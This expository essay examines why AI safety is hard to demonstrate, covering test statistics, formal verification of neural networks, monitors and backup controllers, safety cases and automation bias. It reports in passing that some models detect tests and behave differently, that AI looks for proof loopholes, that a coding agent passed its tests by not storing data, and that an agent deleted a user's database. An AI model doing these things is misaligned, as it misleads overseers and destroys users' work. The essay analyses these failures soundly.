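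Waymo may have direct evidence that its death rate is below the national one by around the end of 2027, when its cars would reach about 570 million miles at 4 million miles a week. If its true rate is 80% lower, it would have an 87% chance of showing a lower rate over that distance, because the result would hold with up to two deaths. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could collect this evidence with a small test fleet, and a large commercial fleet can do so only by carrying passengers before anyone knows whether its death rate is lower.

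### What an update does to earlier evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message from Strigini saying that Kalra and Paddock's result assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo has run many versions of its software in its cars, and its published crash rates combine the miles driven on all of them.

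A single software version rarely drives enough miles for its safety to be judged on its own record. A release used for two months at 4 million miles a week covers about 35 million miles. If it caused no deaths, the rule of three would put its death rate below 8.6 per 100 million miles, which is nearly eight times the national rate. Injury crashes are more informative. At Waymo's usual rate, there would be about 23 over that distance. A release that doubled the risk would cause about 47, which would probably stand out, but one that raised it by 20% would cause about 28, which could easily be chance.

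How much of the earlier evidence still counts after an update depends on what the update changed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. In some large programs, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

A developer could instead rely on its record of good updates. If *n* updates out of *n* have met the requirement, and nothing else is known about the developer's methods, the chance that the next one will is

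**(n + 1)/(n + 2)**

After 20 good updates, the estimated chance that the next one will also be good is about 95%. That is reassuring for a phone app, but not for a fleet that must avoid one-in-a-billion failures. The estimate also assumes that the updates are alike and that someone would have noticed a bad one.

Waymo responds by evaluating every new release before it goes into use and by maintaining a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. On this view, the crash record is mainly evidence about Waymo's process for approving releases. That is a sensible way to use miles driven with earlier releases, but the update that led to the school bus recall shows that a process with a good record can still approve a faulty release.

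Learned models are harder to test after a change than ordinary software. In ordinary software, engineers can often confine a change to one part of the program and retest that part. Retraining a model adjusts numbers that it uses for many inputs, so improving one behavior can change others. Developers can rerun their old tests, but those tests reveal changes only on the inputs they contain.

### When tests don't resemble use

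The rule of three also assumes that each kind of request is as common in the tests as it is in use. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its tests. The rule puts its failure rate below 0.1%, but only for requests like those tested. If 2% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails on half of those, its failure rate in use is at least 1%.

The reliability of ordinary software in a new environment is also hard to predict. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. The problem is worse for learned models, because distribution shift can affect anything they learned from the training data.

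D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), showed that a standard test may also fail to distinguish good models from bad ones. They trained groups of models on the same data, changing only details such as the random numbers that training starts from. The models in a group scored almost equally on the usual test, which used examples set aside from the same data, but differed much more on other kinds of input. For example, models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

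Many different rules can fit the same training data, and which one a model learns depends on chance. A test drawn from the same source can't show which rule the model learned, however large the test is. The models studied were small and specialized by today's standards, and current ones learn from far more varied data. But the same reasoning applies whenever a developer's tests are more like its training data than like real use. The remedy is to test on deliberately different inputs, such as images from another hospital.

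The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that tests before release still do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Tests go out of date, their questions can leak into training data, and they often cover a narrower range of tasks than real work does. For example, METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so good behavior in even a realistic test may not carry over to real use.

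A test made of unusually hard questions will overstate how often a model fails in everyday use. Only data from actual use can show whether a test overstates or understates the failure rate, and by how much.

### Simulation and the search for rare cases

Simulation lets developers test far more than they could in the real world. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They wrote that the limit had become how confident testers could be that the simulation was accurate and that whatever checked the results could recognize a wrong one.

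Simulation helps more when a system has to act less often. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take if each test took a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would still take over a million years to test to their standard, but one that receives a single input a day would take about 16 months. The second system makes so few decisions that each can have a much higher chance of failure and still meet the standard. Simulation is therefore more useful for testing an emergency shutdown system, which seldom has to act, than a car, which makes decisions continuously.

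Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal crashes that only Waymo's software would cause, because the study started from human mistakes.

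Testers can save even more time by simulating only the dangerous moments. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 such cases. That makes one collision per ten million trips, so observing 100 collisions would take about a billion ordinary trips. If testers simulate only the moment when the pedestrian steps out, they need about 100,000 runs. They then divide the collision rate in those runs by 10,000 to get the rate per trip.

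Feng and colleagues used a more sophisticated version in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous maneuvers at critical moments, then corrected for how rare those maneuvers are in real traffic. This sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A speedup of 1,000 would reduce 11 billion miles to 11 million, so this is probably the best answer to Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But the accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of how common each danger is, and the method can't count dangers that the simulation leaves out, such as an unfamiliar pattern of cones.

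Testers can also search for failures without trying to estimate a rate. Nearly all the disclosed weaknesses in the Agent Incident Registry were found before they caused any known harm. Such searches find faults that developers can fix, but they provide little evidence of how many remain, because testers may find nothing only because they looked in the wrong places.

### Staged release and monitoring

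Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even with better tests, so they recommended pilot programs and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability in the pilots. The rule of three shows why gradual release limits the damage. After *n* uses without a failure, the plausible failure rate is at most 3/*n*, so the next *n* uses should bring no more than three failures on average. If the developer instead allows 100 times as many uses, there could be 300 failures.

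A small first stage of release can still miss a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that its automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was off. The company had no specific test for flattery. A larger trial might not have helped, because the company was measuring whether people liked the answers.

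Monitoring systems in use is the only method here that automatically covers real conditions. It can also find failures too rare to show up in any test. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day, a failure that affects one answer in a hundred million happens about ten times a day. But someone has to recognize the failure, and a flooded car is easier to recognize than a subtly wrong legal argument.

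Monitoring also finds a fault only after it has affected somebody, or nearly has. Waymo caught its school bus fault quickly but took more than six weeks to send out a fix. Quick detection is of limited use if the developer can't return to an earlier version or stop the system.

Waiting for stronger evidence can also cause harm. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in which releasing self-driving cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a strong argument for releasing a system that already performs better than what it replaces, but it doesn't support releasing one whose performance nobody has been able to measure.

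### An old problem with some new features

The 1993 papers were about ordinary software, so the difficulty of showing very high reliability by testing is not unique to AI. Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidance for airliner software that set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could reliably estimate them. Regulators relied on good engineering practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

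Butler and Finelli predicted that without a major change in methods, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency" as computers took over critical tasks. People now make a very similar argument about AI. The prediction has not come true in air travel. Airliners depend on far more software than they did in 1993, and fatal accidents have become much rarer per flight.

A system can be extremely reliable even if nobody could have shown this before it went into use. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew how reliable the switches were only because so many had been in use for so long.

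Engineers can also design systems that don't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that figure. An operator who keeps a simple mechanical cutoff alongside an AI controller follows the same approach, provided the two don't fail for the same reason.

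Learned models are harder to test in some ways. Aircraft software has a written specification, so testers know what counts as a wrong output, but nobody can fully specify a good answer to a medical question or safe behavior at every intersection. People also use AI for more varied tasks, and those tasks change faster, which makes it harder to build tests that resemble actual use.

Engineers have traditionally made up for weak test evidence by keeping the design simple. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can analyze a system's reliability accurately only if it has few interacting components and the interactions are simple. A large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, and almost any of them may affect almost any output.

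## What can be proved about a complex model

Testing covers only the inputs that testers try. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement for every input in a defined range. A computer can often find such a proof for a small neural network within minutes. Researchers can prove very little about a language model, partly because the calculation is too large and partly because nobody can write down exactly what the model should do.

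### Proving a limit for two units

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero:

**ReLU(z) = max(0, z)**

Suppose a network with two of these units controls the temperature of a room. Its input, *x*, is how many degrees too warm the room is, and *x* always lies between −1 and 2. One unit runs a cooler at ReLU(*x*) kilowatts, and the other runs a heater at ReLU(−*x*) kilowatts. The network's output is the total power. The wiring can carry 2.5 kilowatts, so the output must never exceed 2.5.

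The quickest way to check this is to carry ranges through the network instead of single numbers.

| | *x* from −1 to 2 | *x* from −1 to 0 | *x* from 0 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooler | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| Heater | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| **Total power** | **0 to 3** | **0 to 1** | **0 to 2** |

For the full range of *x*, the calculated upper limit is 3 kilowatts, which is too high. The network may still be safe, because the calculation treated the two units separately and so allowed for the heater and the cooler both running at full power, which can't happen. Ranges computed this way may be too wide but never too narrow. An upper limit below 2.5 kilowatts would therefore have proved the network safe, but a limit of 3 doesn't show whether it is safe.

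Splitting the range at zero solves the problem, because in each half one unit is off. The total never exceeds 2 kilowatts in either half, so the network meets the requirement for all infinitely many values of *x*.

Larger networks need many more splits. A ReLU unit either passes its input through or outputs zero, and once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the rest is easy arithmetic. But *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Twenty units have about a million, which a computer can check one by one, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

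Most cases are easier than the worst one. If the room were always between 1 and 2 degrees too warm, the heater would always be off and no split would be needed. The Reluplex method first looks for a solution that may break some of the ReLU rules, then repairs the broken ones, and splits on a unit only when repairs don't work. It can ignore many of the units.

### From collision warnings to image classifiers

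Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and uses the courses and speeds of two aircraft, among other inputs, to produce advice on whether to turn. Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close and on a collision course.

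Researchers now compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winning tool solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement, in 1,182.

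| Networks | Adjustable numbers (parameters) per network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
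| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2017, some of the ACAS Xu cases took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per case. Solving a case means determining whether the network meets the requirement, and in a quarter of the ACAS Xu cases the tools found that it does not.

The participants voted on which groups of cases would count towards the 94%, and nearly a third of the cases concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The figure therefore doesn't mean that tools can verify 94% of the networks people use.

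A model's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. The winner proved all 18 requirements for VGG-16, some of which involve changing a single pixel, but failed to solve 77 cases for vision transformers less than a thousandth the size of VGG-16. Tight ranges are harder to compute for transformers because they combine their inputs in more complicated ways than a plain ReLU network does. Transformers are also the usual design for language models.

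Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. The designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the remaining ones would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reported a proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other cases.

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect; the winner gave only one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the machine.

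Language models are much larger than anything in the competition. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their newest models.

Some researchers have begun to study small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked whether GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next word fragment after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. For changes of up to 0.002, the method confirmed this in 40% of 50 samples. Replacing one word would be a much bigger change. The result isn't a full proof because the method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor that the researchers checked only against samples. With a smaller safety factor, the method confirmed 54%, but some of its answers were wrong.

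### Why nobody can state the requirement

The other problem is specifying what to prove, which faster computers would not solve. The ACAS Xu requirements are easy to write down because the networks' inputs are physical quantities. For example, "close and on a collision course" corresponds to ranges of distances, angles and speeds.

A self-driving car's network receives pixels. To prove that it never steers toward a pedestrian, someone would have to define, in pixel values, every image that shows a pedestrian in the car's path. The definition would have to cover people in the rain, in costumes and half hidden behind a van, and if someone could write it, a learned detector would be unnecessary.

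Researchers usually prove something more modest, called local robustness. They start with an image *x* that a network assigns to class *c*, such as "stop sign", and prove that the class stays the same for every image *x′* that is nearly identical:

**score of c for x′ > score of any other class for x′, whenever every pixel value of x′ is within ε of its value in x**

The transformer cases in the competition use images with 3,072 color values, and *ε* allows each value to change by one step out of 255. One proof can therefore cover up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. No test could cover that many, but the images would all look the same to a person. The proof also doesn't show that the model's answer is right, and the two transformers misclassify around 40% of ordinary images.

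The changes can be just as small when researchers describe them in physical terms. Another group of cases concerns networks that recognize objects while a robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter. The winning tool proved 93 of the 100 requirements in this group.

One way to make requirements more meaningful is to attach a second network, an image generator, that turns physical quantities into images. The competition includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. With the generator attached, the controller's inputs become the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The winner solved all 60 of these cases. But the proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, and a real camera might capture something else, such as a dog on the taxiway or fog.

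Text raises the same difficulty. The competition's text classifiers sort sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Researchers rephrased each sentence in many ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The classifier had to treat every point in the box alike, and it failed in 662 of 1,080 cases. Some of those failures may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The box may also miss rephrasings that nobody thought of, and the proof did not cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

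### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving that a system's effects on the world are acceptable. The proof requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then checks whether the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

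The world model can be inexact and still support a proof. Suppose an AI system controls a water tank with 100 liters of free space, and engineers know only that at most 5 liters flow in each minute. They can't predict the water level, but they can prove that the tank won't overflow within 20 minutes. The model is sound if it allows for everything that can happen, even if it also allows for things that can't. If a faulty valve lets in 8 liters a minute, the model isn't sound and the proof doesn't apply.

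Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI systems act in a world that nobody can describe completely. Engineers would also need detailed data about the starting conditions, which they rarely have. Someone who receives a proof about a chatbot can't tell whether the company is running the model the proof describes.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a sound model needs limits rather than precise predictions, so it can do without complete data. Software can also watch for events that the model ruled out and switch to a more cautious controller when one occurs. This is sensible engineering, but one commenter pointed out that the monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee held.

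Learned world models make soundness harder to establish. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to rely on, because errors elsewhere, such as in its observations or memory, can still lead to unsafe decisions.

The two sides are far apart on biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body. Ammann answers that modeling whether the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough. Screening on that basis would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full plan is too hard for now. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

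Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, suggests a much simpler requirement in a comment on Ammann's essay. A DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board had approved. Software can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list, but the board must still make the hard judgment about which sequences are safe.

Dickson also says that advocates promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe rightly calls this inaccurate, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. But someone has to supply the probabilities in the world model, and testing can't measure very small ones before release.

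The disagreement is narrower for some kinds of system. Ammann thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains, which scientists and engineers understand well, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. The same commenter complained that advocates point to well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but point to the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when asked why it matters.

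The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas through a program that Dalrymple led. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, Dalrymple described dropping the selection process for the program's machine-learning track and widening its work on mathematical tools. ARIA now lists cybersecurity as the main application on its *Safeguarded AI* page and attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI. The original plan may still be possible, but the shift probably makes it less likely that critics will soon see the working demonstration they had asked for.

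### When AI writes the proofs

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. The first half of that prediction has come true. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluid flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the company fully formulated its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

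Because a computer checks the proof, people can trust it even when it is too long to read, provided they check what it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises running several tests before relying on Lean code that an AI wrote, partly because AI systems look for loopholes. Lean itself had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Checking is still far better than not checking. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and the three it has since retracted had no Lean code.

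The Navier–Stokes problem is also much easier to specify than good driving. The Clay Mathematics Institute published an exact statement of it in 2000, when it offered a prize for the solution.

Ordinary software is somewhere in between. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such work used to take experts years per project. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude worked on the compiled code, which is the version computers run, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler having translated the programmers' code correctly.

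A complete requirement for software can be very short. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. Lorica contrasts it with a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The agent's version passed every test. Requiring a proof that the database returns whatever a user has saved would have ruled out that version, but someone would have had to think of that requirement.

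Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the difficult part is now choosing the right requirements and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the examples support it.

None of these proofs concern the inside of a learned model. AI can help there indirectly, by writing better verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck with Claude in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 cases and gave no incorrect answers.

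AI can't prove a false claim, however good it becomes at finding proofs. In 1,182 of the competition's cases, a counterexample exists, so the only remedy is to change the network or the requirement. Likewise, if a language model sometimes invents court cases, no one can prove that it never does. A proof that it rarely does might exist, but it would need a precise description of the questions people ask.

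### Limiting what a model can do

Engineers can leave the model unverified and verify something simpler that controls its actions, such as a program that checks an AI agent's every command against a list of permissions. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud business verified Cedar, a language for writing such permissions. "Never delete anything from the live database" is a precise requirement for commands, unlike "be careful with customers' data." If correctly enforced, the first rule would have stopped the Replit agent from deleting its user's database.

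The rule wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a command it does need. An agent with permission to issue refunds can still refund the wrong customer. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes a similar approach, proving properties of the conventional software around a language model rather than of the model itself.

For machines that move, a common design pairs the AI with a simple backup controller. Ammann describes a version in which the AI stays in control only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. Suppose an AI drives a train, and a checking program decides once a second whether to apply the brakes. The AI may continue as long as

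**distance to the next red signal − speed × time between checks ≥ speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)**

A train moving at its top speed of 20 meters per second needs 200 meters to stop if it can slow down by 1 meter per second every second. It may cover another 20 meters before the next check, so the program must brake once the signal is less than 220 meters away. Engineers can prove that this rule works without knowing anything about how the AI drives.

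The proof assumes that the distance, speed and braking rate are correct. A railway can get the signal's position from a map, but a car has to detect a pedestrian, usually with another learned model. If that model misses the pedestrian, the checking program will let the car drive on. The backup also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is normally safe for a train, but the Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut blocked emergency vehicles.

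Evidence of how well these designs work with modern AI is limited. Ammann mentions current or near-future uses in aviation and railways but gives no failure rates. The strongest argument for these designs is that only a small program needs a proof, and people and AI systems are already good at proofs of that kind.

Companies can also restrict where and when a system operates. In the heating example, a narrower temperature range made the proof easier, and restrictions similarly make testing easier. The best evidence that restrictions help is Waymo's record, which was good on city streets and worse after its cars began carrying the public on freeways, although other things changed too.

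A restriction works only if the system stays within it. A company can easily keep its cars off a particular road, but keeping them off flooded roads is harder because it can't always predict which roads will flood. Ammann also suggests approving a system for only a short period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes another check.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in one argument. Its main claim might be that a hospital's triage software is safe enough for adults in one emergency department. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the software recognizes strokes often enough, that nurses can overrule it, and that it refuses to assess children. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a clinical trial for stroke recognition and a proof about the age check for the refusal to assess children. Reviewers can then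 look for the weakest claim.

The safety case format can't make up for missing evidence, and it can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that led to the fire. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

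Doubt about the argument also limits how safe anyone can claim a system to be. Suppose a safety case concludes that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. If the system would fail once in 1,000 hours when the argument is wrong, the chance of failure in a given hour is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the safety case. Improving the proof of a single component would hardly change that number if the mistake is more likely to be in an assumption about how people use the system.

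Waymo's safety case didn't prevent the faulty school bus update, though nobody knows how many other faulty updates the process stopped. The faulty update is a reason to have outsiders review safety cases, and to revise a safety case when a failure contradicts one of its claims.

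## Whether the difficulty of verification is the underlying cause

Developers can't prove that a complex model is safe, and their tests often miss its rarest faults. Some faults therefore remain at release, and users find them. On this account, failures increase along with use because each new use can expose a fault that nobody could have found earlier.

If most failures come from faults that no affordable test would have revealed, the failure rate will fall slowly. But it could fall quickly, without any advance in verification, if most come from faults that somebody knew about or could have found in an afternoon.

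A problem from early computer control fits the first possibility well. Simple controllers such as thermostats had worked for years without surprises, but in the 1970s and 1980s engineers had trouble with adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting their own settings. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how such a controller could run smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down again. During calm periods it received too little information to keep its settings accurate, so they drifted until it became unstable. The oscillation then supplied the missing information. Designers couldn't predict this because it happened only when the controller was running real equipment. Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that greater complexity tends to bring greater risk.

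### Six ways AI causes harm

Many incidents have little to do with hidden faults. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examines entries in the AI Incident Database and identifies six ways AI leads to harm, three of them intentional. The last column below gives a rough judgment of whether verifying the model would prevent each kind of harm.

| Mechanism | Intentional? | Example | Would verifying the model help? |
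| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm by design | Yes | An app that makes fake nude images | No |
| Misuse | Yes | Criminals use a chatbot to write malware | Partly |
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | A prompt gets around a chatbot's safeguards | Partly |
| AI failures | No | A false face match leads to an arrest | Yes |
| Failures of human oversight | No | A driver doesn't take over in time | Only if the model then needs no supervision |
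| Integration harm | No | A scheduling program gives café staff unpredictable hours | No |

The difficulty of verification only partly explains misuse, because a model often can't tell what a user intends. A fraudulent email and an honest one may contain the same words, in which case a safeguard that blocks one also blocks the other.

Integration harm occurs when a working system doesn't suit the place where people use it. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound, in 2016. An evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, doubling the earlier number. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. A detector with no false alarms could have caused the same delay.

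Hoffmann checked the six categories against a random sample of 200 incidents. An incident could fall into more than one category. AI failures contributed to 89 incidents (44.5%). Another 48 (24%) were either harm by design or misuse, but there was too little information about the systems to tell which. Most incidents were unintentional, but fewer than half involved the kind of malfunction that verification is meant to prevent, even though Hoffmann defines AI failure broadly enough to include biased output.

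The mix of reported incidents has also changed. When Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents in the same database in 2021, they found some malicious intent in eight, or 9%. In the batch from May to July 2026, about half of the entries were misuse. "Malicious intent" and "misuse" are defined differently, but probably not differently enough to explain the increase. Much of the growth in reported incidents therefore has a cause other than the difficulty of verifying models.

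The 89 failures don't all support the argument about verification. Hoffmann points out that they could have happened because testing methods aren't good enough or because companies didn't use the methods they had, and the sample doesn't separate these explanations. In another classification in the AI Incident Database, the AI is listed as the main cause of 699 incidents and people as the main cause of 281, but these are also only the immediate causes, and an error made by a model can be one that its developer could easily have found.

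That seems to have happened in Arkansas, where an algorithm set the hours of home care that people with disabilities received under Medicaid. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and calculated the wrong hours for more than 19% of recipients. Many of them complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Working out the hours by hand for 15 randomly chosen recipients would have had about a 96% chance of revealing at least one error.

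Cases like this led Hoffmann to conclude that harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, since simple, single-purpose systems caused many of the incidents. This counts against the idea that complexity is the main cause. But the conclusion rests on examples rather than a calculated correlation, and nobody knows how much people used each system. A simple algorithm that handles millions of cases could cause more incidents than a powerful one that fails more often. *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"*, a summary from CSET, the Georgetown center where Hoffmann works, also says the pattern may change as companies and governments adopt general-purpose models more widely.

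### When the person checking trusts the machine

Companies often deal with an unverified model by having someone check its output. This helps only if the checker notices errors and acts on them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the system gave no alert.

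Hoffmann describes an extreme case in which the testing organization ETS used voice recognition software to catch people taking an English test for somebody else. The test could be used to meet Britain's visa requirements. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before ETS could declare a result invalid. They agreed that more than half of the flagged tests were invalid and classified the rest as questionable. The British government then canceled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

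Discovering that the software was poor did not require better verification methods. The reviewers may not have known how to compare voices, and each saw one recording at a time, but anyone who had counted the first hundred flags could have seen that either almost everybody was cheating or the software was useless.

Drivers face a different problem, because they have to watch a system that usually works. Hoffmann reports that NHTSA investigated crashes involving driver-assistance systems and found many in which the system handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognize a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people make poor backups for automation because they lose track of the situation when they aren't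 in control. Blaming the driver can also draw attention away from the decision to rely on a human backup.

Some people notice a problem but have reasons not to overrule the system. NarxCare, a tool that American doctors and pharmacists use, scores patients on their risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. But in some states the police can see the data without a warrant, and doctors who fear losing their licenses rely heavily on the scores. As a result, some patients in pain don't get the medication they need.

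Several recent experiments have measured how well people catch AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

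Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those with some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the faulty recommendations lowered scores only on the three cases they concerned, doctors lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

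The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School included such a group in experiments on reasoning puzzles. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), people who consulted a chatbot scored 25 points higher than the group without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a chatbot raises people's average score if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. People can therefore benefit from AI even if they catch few of its errors, but their checking then gives little protection against those errors.

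Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

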